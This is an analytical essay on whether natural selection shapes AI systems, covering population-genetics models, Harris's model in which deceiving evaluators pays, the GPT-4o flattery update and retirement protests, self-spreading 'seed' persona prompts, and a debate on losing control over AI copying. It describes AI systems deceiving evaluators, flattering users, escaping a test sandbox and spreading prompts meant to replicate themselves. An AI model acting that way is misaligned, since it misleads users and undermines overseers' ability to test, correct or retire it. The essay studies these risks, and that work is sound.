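The trait in the equation can also be fitness itself. If copies are exact, the second term disappears, and the average fitness of the population rises by the variance in fitness divided by its average. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher called a version of this result the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.2 copies to 1.5 as the carriers' share grows. A variance cannot be negative, so without copying errors average fitness never falls. It stops rising once every system is as fit as the fittest one in the original population,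 because exact copying cannot produce a fitter one.

### How long it takes

A very rare trait can take many generations to become common, even when its carriers leave more copies than others do. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by the number of copies that carriers leave for each copy that others leave. For a trait to spread from one system in a million to half the population, that ratio has to grow about a millionfold. If carriers leave twice as many copies as others, this takes about 20 generations.

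| Copies carriers leave, relative to others | Generations from one in a million to half | With one generation an hour | With one generation every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 20 | 20 hours | 5 years |
| 1.1 times as many | 145 | 6 days | 36 years |
| 1.01 times as many | 1,388 | 58 days | 347 years |

How fast a trait spreads depends as much on the length of a generation as on the size of the advantage. A copy took about an hour in the laboratory break-in tests, and at that rate a trait with a 10% advantage would take over within a week. For AI models, a plausible gap between one version and the next that people build from it is three months. At that rate, the same advantage would hardly show before the technology had become very different, so only large advantages could matter. Files such as system prompts, which people can edit and share within a day, fall somewhere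 in between.

### When copying is too inaccurate

In the example where a fifth of the carriers' copies lose the trait, its share climbs from 20% to 34%, 49% and 59% over the next three generations, then levels off at 70%, where selection adds carriers as fast as copying errors remove them. If more copies lose the trait, its share levels off lower, and if enough do, it falls to zero.

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out where this happens in 1971, in his theory of how early molecules could have evolved. A variant persists only if it leaves more faithful copies than its competitors leave copies of any kind. If it leaves W times as many copies as they do, and a share Q of its copies are faithful, the condition is:

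W × Q > 1

A variant that copies itself three times as fast as its competitors persists only if more than a third of its copies are faithful. Below that level, called the error threshold, it disappears even though it still copies itself fastest.

The threshold also limits how much a copy can inherit. If a text contains ten points and each retelling has a 90% chance of keeping each point, only about 35% of retellings keep all ten. That is just enough for a text with a threefold advantage, and an eleventh point would put it below the threshold. At 99% accuracy, a text with the same advantage could contain 109 points. This is one reason the texts that spread most reliably between agents included instructions to copy them word for word.

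A computer normally copies a weights file without error, so the threshold sets no practical limit on copying weights. It matters for ideas that agents pass on in their own words and for traits passed on through training data. In the ten-generation experiment on owl preferences, each generation after the first kept about 90% of the previous generation's rate. Models with such a trait would have to leave at least roughly 11% more copies than others for selection to offset that loss.

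Inaccurate copying can also let an agent that leaves fewer copies win. Suppose one agent leaves 3 copies on average, but its software is so delicate that only 30% of them work, while another leaves 1.5 and 90% of them work. The first averages 0.9 working copies and the second 1.35. Biologists call this survival of the flattest because the winner sits on a broad, low plateau, where small changes do little harm, instead of a high, narrow peak. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. The effect favours AI systems whose prompts and tools still work after someone edits them.

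### Chance in small populations

The formulas so far describe averages. A new variant begins as a single copy, which can easily be lost by chance before it reproduces.

Suppose the number of copies each system leaves varies randomly around its average, as the number of calls to an office varies from hour to hour. If ordinary systems average 1 copy, a new variant that averages 2 still dies out about 20% of the time, and one that averages 1.1 dies out 82% of the time. Similarly, in the experiments with random computer code, a single working copier planted among random programs took over only 22% of the time.

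The same figures apply to an AI system that copies itself outside human control. With a reproduction number of 1.1, the number of copies grows on average, but the line started by a single copy would still die out about four times in five. If ten copies were released at once, all ten lines would die out only 14% of the time. A person who deliberately launches many copies therefore needs much less luck than a single escaped system would.

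Traits that give no advantage can also spread by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. In a population of constant size, a useless trait that starts in one of 100 systems has a 1% chance of eventually taking over, and one that starts in one of a million has a one-in-a-million chance. Chance outweighs selection when a trait's advantage is smaller than roughly 1 divided by the size of the population, so among 100 systems, an advantage of less than 1% hardly matters.

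For AI, the population size that matters is the number of separate copying decisions. If a company chooses among five candidate models and installs the winner on a million machines, chance affects the outcome as much as it would in a population of five. Drift is therefore a serious alternative to selection as an explanation whenever a trait spreads among a few widely used models.

### AI systems that design their successors

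All of this assumes that copies mostly resemble their parents. If AI systems designed their successors, each generation might differ greatly from the last, and the second term of the Price equation could far outweigh the first. Harris built a mathematical model of that case.

In biology, mutations are small and random, and another mutation can often reverse them. Harris replaces mutation with a tree of programs, in which each program branches to every successor it might design, and each branch has a probability. Designs never repeat, so a lineage only moves outward. Harris justifies this by the number of possible programs. The number that would fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, and although nearly all of those programs would crash or do nothing, a great many working ones should remain.

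Each generation has three steps:

1. Humans give every program a share of computing power, and that share is its fitness.
2. The program uses its share to produce successors, following the probabilities on its branches.
3. The successors become the new generation, and humans allocate computing power again.

Humans control the fitness in this model. They do not control what a program designs, though they can decline to run it.

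A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times the size of B's. After three generations, B's line has 4 programs and A's has 3. After ten, B's has 512 and A's still has 3.

Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor per generation its lineage exponent. It is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. Some lines fluctuate so much that this mean never settles on a single number, and for these Harris uses an upper and a lower value. Program A has a lineage exponent of 1, and B has 2.

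A descendant's lineage exponent can equal but never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already includes the best that any of its descendants will do. Suppose that every program designs two successors, one better than itself and one worse, and that the size of the step halves each generation. The first program has a fitness of 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The line that always takes the better step approaches a fitness of 2. A line that starts with the worse step can never get above 1, even if it takes the better step every time afterwards. Lines that have taken a worse step may keep growing for some time, but their share of the population shrinks toward zero.

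### Why fitness need not rise

The model does not guarantee that such a process would improve AI systems over time. If each program designs exactly one successor, humans have nothing to choose between. Fitness then falls toward zero if every successor is a little worse than its designer. A capable AI might design worse successors because it is bad at design or, as Harris suggests, because a temporary decline might sometimes be necessary for later success.

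A weak safeguard is for every program to have at least some fixed chance, which Harris calls η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the highest fitness that any line can reach. If η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 5, long-run growth is at least 0.5. Average fitness can still rise and fall forever.

Harris gets a much stronger result from a condition called η-locking. Each program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only copies like itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any lineage can reach, and nearly every program ends up close to it.

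Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 produces a locked copy one time in ten and a useless successor the other nine times. The useless successors get no computing power and leave no descendants. The locked copies double every generation, so they soon make up the whole population despite the 90% failure rate. Whenever a line produces a better program, it leaves a locked copy of that program, which outgrows everything worse.

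When fitness has an upper limit, locked systems, which no longer redesign themselves, approach 100% of the population over time. Hintze's small language models, which memorised their genomes and stopped changing, ended up in a similar state.

If fitness has no upper limit, locking does not prevent failures from recurring. A new design may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its descendants vastly outnumber the locked copies, and most of those descendants may be useless. Average fitness then reaches ever higher values, but a large part of the population can repeatedly have zero fitness. Harris has not settled whether the average can also keep dropping back to low levels.

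### What recursive self-improvement adds

Selection can act on AI systems that lack recursive self-improvement. In the Price example, none of the 100 systems designed anything, yet a trait went from 10% to 25% in a generation. When copying is exact, Fisher's theorem guarantees that average fitness will not fall. Harris's result nearly reverses the usual assumption that selection requires recursive self-improvement, because the ability to redesign successors removes that guarantee. Locking restores the guarantee by making copying exact again.

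Today's AI systems come close to locking by default, because a saved weights file doesn't change and people can keep running it as long as they have the machines. In the model, a locked copy also keeps its fitness forever. That is less realistic, since an old AI system can lose its users when their needs change.

Self-redesign does add a supply of new designs. Ordinary selection can only act on the differences that people, copying errors and self-editing agents provide. When copying is exact and nobody adds anything new, it ends with the best variant already in the population. Systems that design their successors can go far beyond that in large steps, so a trait could appear and spread within a few generations instead of building up over hundreds. Self-redesign also changes which systems spread, because a line benefits from being good at designing successors as well as from being useful now.

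A trait that makes AI systems copy themselves can spread if systems with the trait leave more copies than those without it, and if the copies are accurate enough to preserve the trait. Neither condition requires a system that is superintelligent or able to improve itself. Self-redesign can speed up this selection, but it carries some risk of disrupting it.

### When deceiving evaluators pays

Harris then uses the model to ask what happens if humans cannot tell a useful AI system from one that only appears useful. He splits each program into two parts, its real capability and its strategy for deceiving evaluators. A program's fitness is the total computing power it receives for the two parts. The parts evolve independently, so being deceptive doesn't affect how well a system designs capable successors.

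With locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection pushes both parts to their maximum. Suppose capability can add up to 5 units of fitness and deception up to 2. The fittest possible system has a fitness of 7, and a fully capable system that never deceives has a fitness of 5. If the two start in equal numbers, the deceptive one outnumbers the honest one by about 29 to 1 after ten generations. High capability doesn't protect the honest system, because the deceptive one is equally capable.

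In this model, deceptive systems have an advantage only if evaluators don't catch them often enough to cancel the benefit of deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, such as performance on a defined computing task, instead of human judgment. Systems might still learn to cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer favour skill at misleading people in particular. However, many things people want from AI, such as sound advice, are hard to test this way.

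A population with high average fitness can also produce rare disasters. If 99.99% of a million systems are close to the highest possible fitness, 100 are not, and one of those might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Harris proves that the expected benefit to humans settles at the level associated with the highest fitness, but only if no single system can do unlimited harm.

The model leaves out much of what real AI systems do. Its programs do not communicate, form alliances or respond to other systems or humans, and they cannot change how they design successors when circumstances change. The tree also rules out merging two systems or reusing parts of older ones, which developers already do routinely. Because the model tracks proportions instead of individual systems, nothing in it dies out by chance. In a real population of ten systems, a 1% chance of producing a locked copy would often produce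 none, and a good design could vanish before anything preserved it.

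## Selection by users, developers and markets

In Harris's model, humans allocate the computing power, and in practice they still allocate nearly all of it. A company runs an AI system on thousands of servers because customers pay to use it, and a hobbyist downloads one because a friend praised it. Neither system needs to be able to copy itself, so the dispute is over which traits spread through people's choices and whether any of those traits work against the people choosing.

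### The case that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selfish systems would win. By selfish he means that a system spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies and armed forces that delegate more work to AI outcompete those that delegate less. They hand over larger and larger decisions and, after months or years without a mistake, stop checking them.
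2. Many different agents will exist, because a bank, an army and a household each have reasons to adapt a model to their own needs.
3. Each generation will resemble the one before, since developers customise earlier versions, reuse designs and training data that worked, and imitate their rivals.
4. People will adopt some agents more widely than others, and some of the traits that win adoption are harmful.
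5. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that harmful traits make AI agents more likely to be adopted, and Hendrycks gives several examples. An agent may only appear useful, for instance by telling its owner what the owner already believes. A firm is more likely to keep an agent that is built into its daily operations than one that is easy to switch off. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. Whenever breaking the law is advantageous, the first agent does better, and competitors copy it.

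Natural selection can favour kindness, for example between relatives or partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will hold between people and AI systems that far outperform them. He also does not expect responsible developers to solve the problem, because others would build less altruistic agents that outcompete theirs.

One of his own examples, the evolution of web browsers, shows how much the argument depends on that claim about harmful traits. Chrome won users from Internet Explorer with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology behind Chrome. Browsers varied, inherited features and competed, and the main result was better browsers. Competition produces something harmful only if the traits that win users also hurt them or other people.

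In an April 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. He wanted a model that included two things. First, humans will "reproduce and recommend those AIs that please them", as people were already doing when they chose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. Second, owners can set terms for AI agents as they do for employees. If the agents are indifferent to risk, a contract that ties reward to results could get the owner the best possible outcome. Agents that dislike risk would slack somewhat, and people would stop investing in any that slacked altogether.

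In two 2026 models, one by Lo and Zhao and the other by Harris, humans do the selecting. Whether selection in these models favours helpful or deceptive AI depends largely on how well people can tell help from the appearance of help.

Suppose assistant A gets 10% of its answers wrong and users notice half of the errors, so they complain about 5% of its answers. Assistant B gets 20% wrong, but it is so agreeable that users notice only one error in five, so they complain about 4%. A company that keeps whichever assistant draws fewer complaints will keep the one that makes twice as many mistakes. An assistant as accurate as A and as agreeable as B would draw complaints about only 2% of its answers. Selecting for fewer complaints therefore favors both accuracy and agreeableness.

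### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They rely on the scales by which Godfrey-Smith, in a framework he calls Darwinian spaces, rates processes as more or less Darwinian. One scale is how smoothly success changes when an individual changes slightly. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Empires are a marginal case, because they grow and shrink without having offspring, and so are most computer viruses. On four other scales, Boudry and Friederich's comparison of wild organisms with AI comes out roughly like this:

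| Scale | Typical wild population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Line of descent | One or two parents | Many sources, including rivals' products |
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely designers who can partly foresee the effects |
| What decides survival | Blind circumstance | Developers, customers and regulators with preferences |

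Boudry and Friederich consider the last of these the most important. Dogs, like wolves, vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring. But people kill dogs that attack humans or stop them from breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient breeds. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody with foresight does the choosing. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between these two meanings, citing Godfrey-Smith's remark that it has no theoretical importance within biology. They reply that it is crucial for predicting whether AI will be selfish.

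Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so cats are only partly domesticated. AI models pass this test easily, since GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. The 2026 exchange in *PNAS* is about whether humans will keep that control. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system need not be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

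They also dispute that competition erodes safety. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power likewise became one of the safest energy sources. The authors concede that AI is harder to regulate, because people use it for almost everything and engineers poorly understand its inner workings. They note that breeders were in a similar position before genetics and occasionally produced poisonous potatoes.

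Those comparisons leave out that chatbot users' preferences can conflict with their safety. Airline passengers don't want their plane to crash, but people do enjoy flattery. A popular version of Boudry and Friederich's argument, which Boudry posted in February 2025, describes current selection pressures on AI as "the opposite of selfishness" and mentions that consumers complain that safe chatbots are boring. Those complaints are evidence against that claim, because they show that customers want something different from what developers' safety teams want.

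Hendrycks had already answered part of this criticism in an appendix. He argued that people who are nominally in control choose under pressure, so they select whatever keeps them competitive. Once an organisation depends on an agent, it has even less freedom to choose. Darwin described a process between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. The history of one OpenAI model resembles unconscious selection more than planned breeding.

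### What users rewarded in April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT from May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates such models. During training, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI then runs automated tests, has experienced staff try the new version, and gives it to a small number of users to see whether they prefer it.

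Users' ratings can change how a model behaves, and their preferences help decide whether OpenAI copies the new version to all its servers. Only the decision to copy is selection among whole models, because training alters one model without producing competing copies.

The update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 flattered users. It also had the unintended effect of "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

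By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and the next day began restoring the earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

A flattering version of a model replaced another version in ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. Flattery, which Hendrycks had listed among the traits likely to spread, may have helped it do so, or at least did not prevent it. The flattering version lasted about five days, because OpenAI disliked what it had selected and reversed the change, as Boudry and Friederich would expect breeders to do. OpenAI also changed its criteria, promising to block a launch over a model's personality even when user tests look good.

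The ratings' contribution is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A test of whole models cannot separate their effects, so flattery may have spread along with changes that users liked more.

The episode also bears on Boudry and Friederich's objection to an argument about deception. They agree that a selfish AI might hide its motives to survive selection, but object that this explanation assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Flattery can be explained without that assumption, because a version that seems more helpful than it is can pass user tests without having any goal of its own. But this explains only the spread of flattery, and it would take a further argument to get from there to a drive for power.

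### The model that users brought back

In August 2025 users reversed one of OpenAI's decisions. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reconstructed most of the history from the company's records:

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launched it, and it became ChatGPT's default |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced it, and most users lost access |
| Within days | OpenAI restored it for paying users after protests |
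| Late September 2025 | OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in sensitive conversations, whichever model the user had picked |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT version from its service for software developers, where an older version remained |

GPT-4o was the default for 451 days and remained in ChatGPT for another 190, apart from the few days in August. Most of those 190 days can be attributed to the protest, which ran largely under the hashtag #keep4o on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, 13% described dependence on it for work, and 6% did both. One user called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business".

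The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four each, so they cannot represent ChatGPT's users as a whole, but they may well represent the people who pressed the company to reverse its decision. Lai also found a link between posts about losing the ability to choose and protest in the language of rights, and concluded that the forced change helped turn private complaints into a movement. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. The reasons users gave in them included the relationships they had built through long use, whether the replacement was adequate, and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

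Some of these reasons concern traits of the model, such as its warmth, which a successor could inherit. Others concern only users' history with it. A person who has spent a year learning a model's quirks will miss it whatever the quirks are. This familiarity kept GPT-4o running, but OpenAI could not build it into a new model, much as a copy of an AI system that happens to run on a fast machine cannot pass that machine on to its own copies.

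Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that people would grow attached to charming AI systems and be outraged at suggestions to destroy them. Others drew a similar lesson from the protests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers why companies may keep such systems longer than is technically optimal.

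Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement, but OpenAI still retired it despite continuing protests. In announcing the retirement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but this figure understates its popularity among those who had the choice, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

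OpenAI had never published GPT-4o's weights, so users who could not keep the model tried to imitate it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on these attempts a few days before the model's retirement. Earlier, when the companion app Soulmate closed, some of its users tried to "reincarnate" their companions on other services, according to a study cited by Lai.

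### Whether staying in use counts as reproducing

OpenAI started running GPT-4o again in August 2025 after users protested. The return counts toward the model's fitness even though it produced no successor, because each server running a model holds a copy of its weights, and the protest raised the number of copies in use. Hendrycks goes further and argues that selection doesn't need reproduction, only some similarity between one version and the next. A model that lasts meets that condition because it stays nearly identical to its earlier self.

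But survival alone has limited effects. Suppose a company offers five models and protests save only the two warmest from retirement. The average warmth of its models rises, though none of them is warmer than before. For a trait to build up, developers have to make new models that inherit it and sometimes have more of it.

That seems to have happened with GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI wrote that feedback from its users "directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2", with changes to personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The trait passed to later models because developers studied what people missed and restored some of it, whether or not those models shared any weights with GPT-4o. Boudry and Friederich argue that this kind of borrowing makes AI evolution less Darwinian because it tangles lines of descent, but the tangling hardly affects whether a trait spreads.

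OpenAI also did not carry over all of GPT-4o's traits. According to Wu, the company counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4o. A deliberate breeder would likewise try to keep the warmth while reducing the dependence. It is unclear whether the two can be separated, since much of the protest came from people who depended on the warmth.

Individual models are retired quickly. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the date GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT, less than a month after GPT-4o did. At that pace, whether a trait persists across releases matters more than whether a particular model survives one of them.

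### Personas that users carried elsewhere

GPT-4o also led to a stranger kind of copying, in which users spread characters the model had played. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand, avoiding AI assistance in case it distorted the results.

The cases followed a common course, though the timing and order varied:

1. Around April 2025, a user reported that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a character, usually with its own name.
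2. The user posted a manifesto on the character's behalf, with much talk of spirals, recursion and consciousness.
3. The user's other interests faded from the account, and the AI came to write most of its posts.
4. The pair began a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights, or material meant to enter the training data of future models.

Many projects produced what their creators call seeds and spores. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. A spore is a fuller record of one character, meant to let it reappear in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a character of the right sort. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project, and quotes one user's joke, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

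A seed prompt can be copied exactly and works on models from several companies. The model only has to follow the prompt, and humans do the rest of the work of spreading it. Instructions to spread a seed prompt are therefore a plausible replicating trait, and they can outlast the model that wrote them.

Lopez did not count how many new cases each seed produced or compare seeds that differed in content, so it is unclear whether selection acted on the seeds. Lopez also searched specifically for accounts that fitted the pattern, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common it is. Even 5,000 such accounts would have been one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, although a search of Reddit would miss anyone who kept the character to themselves.

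Lopez's own observations also suggest that many characters did not descend from one another. Most of the main themes seem to have arisen independently, and some users were upset to find that insights they had thought were theirs alone also appeared on other people's accounts. If GPT-4o produced similar characters for thousands of people separately, the resemblance came from the model, not from characters copying one another.

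The timing fits that reading. Cases were rare before 2025, surged at the start of April and declined noticeably from August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. If each character had led, on average, to more than one new character through seeds alone, the number of cases should have kept growing on other models. The decline suggests that this reproduction number was below 1, and that the phenomenon depended on a steady supply of new characters from GPT-4o. The decline is not proof, because Lopez still found some new cases after 7 August, and GPT-4o came back within days for paying users.

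### What else could explain the personas

In a prominent reply to Lopez's post, a commenter attributed the spread to users' beliefs. The commenter argued that people who think a chatbot's character is a sentient being in trouble post its messages out of misguided altruism, and that calling the character a parasite explains nothing. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a self-replicating text without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism or curiosity, but thought that the characters also inflated users' sense of their own importance.

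Seeds can undergo selection even if they spread because of what people believe. One version of the cake recipe spread because guests liked butter, and the recipe still underwent selection. Similarly, a seed that persuades more people that it speaks for a suffering mind would leave more copies. The reply therefore describes how selection on seeds would have to work, and is right that evidence is needed about which texts people find persuasive.

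Training data is a more serious alternative explanation, because it could produce the resemblance without any copying between users. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, language models learn from their training text to play a vast range of characters, including the assistant people talk to. On this view, a conversation about consciousness and awakening could prompt GPT-4o to play a mystical AI like those in fiction, and similar conversations would produce similar characters.

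Training on approval could also have contributed. A reader replying to *Persona Parasitology*, an essay from early 2026, suggested that a model trained for engagement or upvotes would learn to write vaguely spiritual text, since some people respond to it very strongly. The new ratings signal in the April 2025 update cannot have started the surge, which began about three weeks earlier. Lopez suspects an update of 27 March instead. OpenAI had trained its models on some user feedback before that, so the reader's suggestion remains possible but untested.

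*Persona Parasitology* takes the biological comparison further than Lopez did, arguing that the pattern of text is what replicates and that the character is closer to a symptom. A character could sincerely wish its user well while belonging to a pattern that spreads by harming people. The harm should depend on how the pattern spreads. Patterns that persist through long private relationships do better if the user stays healthy enough to keep talking, whereas for patterns that spread through public posts, the user has to function only until the post goes up, and a dramatic breakdown might even attract attention.

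The essay's most testable prediction was that within about a year, distinct strains would appear, each suited to its own way of spreading and its own audience. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. Nobody appears to have published this comparison yet.

### Selection for pleasing and selection for copying

People reliably spread AI systems that are useful, agreeable and warm, and they keep familiar ones running longer than the owner intended. The evidence is strongest for usefulness, which drives most of the market. There is also good evidence for warmth, which was part of the reason OpenAI restored one model and redesigned later ones. Flattery passed one round of user testing before OpenAI removed it. None of these cases shows people favouring an AI because it seeks power, and on that point Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument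 so far.

All of these traits replicate, but the copies are a by-product of people getting something they like. Selection for copying in a stricter sense would favour systems that are better at getting themselves copied, regardless of how much people like them. The seeds come closest to this because they are meant to spread, but without counts of their descendants, nobody can tell whether the seeds that were better at spreading became more common.

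To separate the two, researchers could compare characters that ask to be passed on with characters that don't but that users enjoy equally. If the ones that ask are copied more, people's behaviour is selecting for copying. Existing studies of GPT-4o's users can't settle this, because they recorded what people wrote about a single model without varying anything.

How a trait spreads matters most when people change their minds. A trait that spreads only by pleasing people stops spreading once those who control the servers no longer want it, as the flattering update did within a week, but one that spreads by securing its own copies could continue. GPT-4o was an intermediate case. In August 2025 OpenAI wanted to remove it and its users did not, and it remained in use for six months because it still pleased enough paying users.

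## Whether humans keep control of copying

OpenAI could withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it ran every copy. Where control works that well, the people who control copying do remove traits they dislike, so the argument's premise on control is false. In 2026 two biologists, an AI researcher and a philosopher debated how long such control will last, mainly in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

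Viktor Müller studies how viruses evolve, Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a standard work on how life became more complex. Their April paper is about "evolvable AI", which they define in the abstract (reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*) as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Boudry answered with *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary condensed from his essay on the sorcerer's apprentice. The three published a reply on 2 July, and Boudry responded on his blog.

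### Breeders and ecosystems

In the breeder scenario, humans decide which variants reproduce. This already happens with parts of AI systems. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives examples from the paper, including Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve prompts by repeated variation and selection. Another example, AutoML-Zero, started from basic arithmetic and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

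In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a goal. Variants become more common because they spread, persist, take resources or get around restrictions. The parasites and cheats in Ray's Tierra evolved this way, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard selfish behaviour as the default outcome in such conditions.

They think current research is moving in that direction, and one of their main examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Because the agents write code, an agent that codes better may also be better at producing its successors. Boudry objects that humans chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and completing coding exercises, and that the scores largely determine which agents have offspring. This is a fair objection, since the system breeds for something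 its designers want. According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper itself concedes that such systems run in sandboxes (isolated test environments), that people still maintain the machines, and that the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe.

The stronger evidence comes from models and agent templates that anyone can download. They are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, as when thousands of people, often without any plan, produced medieval crops and dog breeds. Boudry adds that AI systems are less likely to converge on one selfish type when people select for many different things.

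The history is right, but the premise about control holds only if someone can remove a trait from the whole population. People may have complete control over their own copies without anyone being able to do that. If 1,000 people hold copies of a dangerous model, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting theirs when asked, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement or for getting past filters, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry accepts that this could do harm and compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. In his view, the harm would still come from human intentions, so calling the AI "selfish" explains nothing. He makes the same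 objection to Müller and colleagues' suggestion that sugar beet and cannabis may have been controlling the people who bred them for sucrose and THC.

Much of this dispute is about words, since cigarettes kill people whatever we call the process that produced them. The distinction still affects which remedies work. A law that makes an addictive product unprofitable can end a trait that a company breeds for profit, but it would have little effect on software that can spread without a seller.

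### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers breed animals for milk, meat or fur colour, none of which helps an animal decide when it will reproduce. AI developers select for test scores in reasoning and skill. A caption from the April paper, reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, states that this kind of selection may erode human control. Thousands of years of breeding made livestock easier to manage, but an AI bred for intelligence should get better at deceiving people and escaping them. On this view, people keep control because they are cleverer than what they breed, and AI developers are reducing that advantage.

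Boudry answers that greater ability does not bring a wish to escape, citing chess programs as his main example. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The replication tests give each side some support. Success in UK AISI's tests rose sharply, so the gap in ability is closing, but UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts, so the tendency to replicate has not grown with ability. Still, a system with enough skill can get past a barrier while pursuing a task, without any wish to be free. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment while trying to solve a benchmark. A reader commenting on Boudry's second essay called that incident functional self-preservation and replication. "Replication" overstates it, because no published account describes a model copying itself, but the models did defeat a measure meant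 to contain them.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. If testers run 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model handling a million requests a day would fail about 300 times a day.

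Boudry accepts that developers may not understand what happens inside their systems, but points out that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genetics. The comparison works better for common faults than for rare ones, because a breeder who overlooks one vicious puppy has one vicious dog, whereas a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy. Having identical copies also makes repair easier, as long as one company runs them all and can replace them together.

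### Deception without a motive

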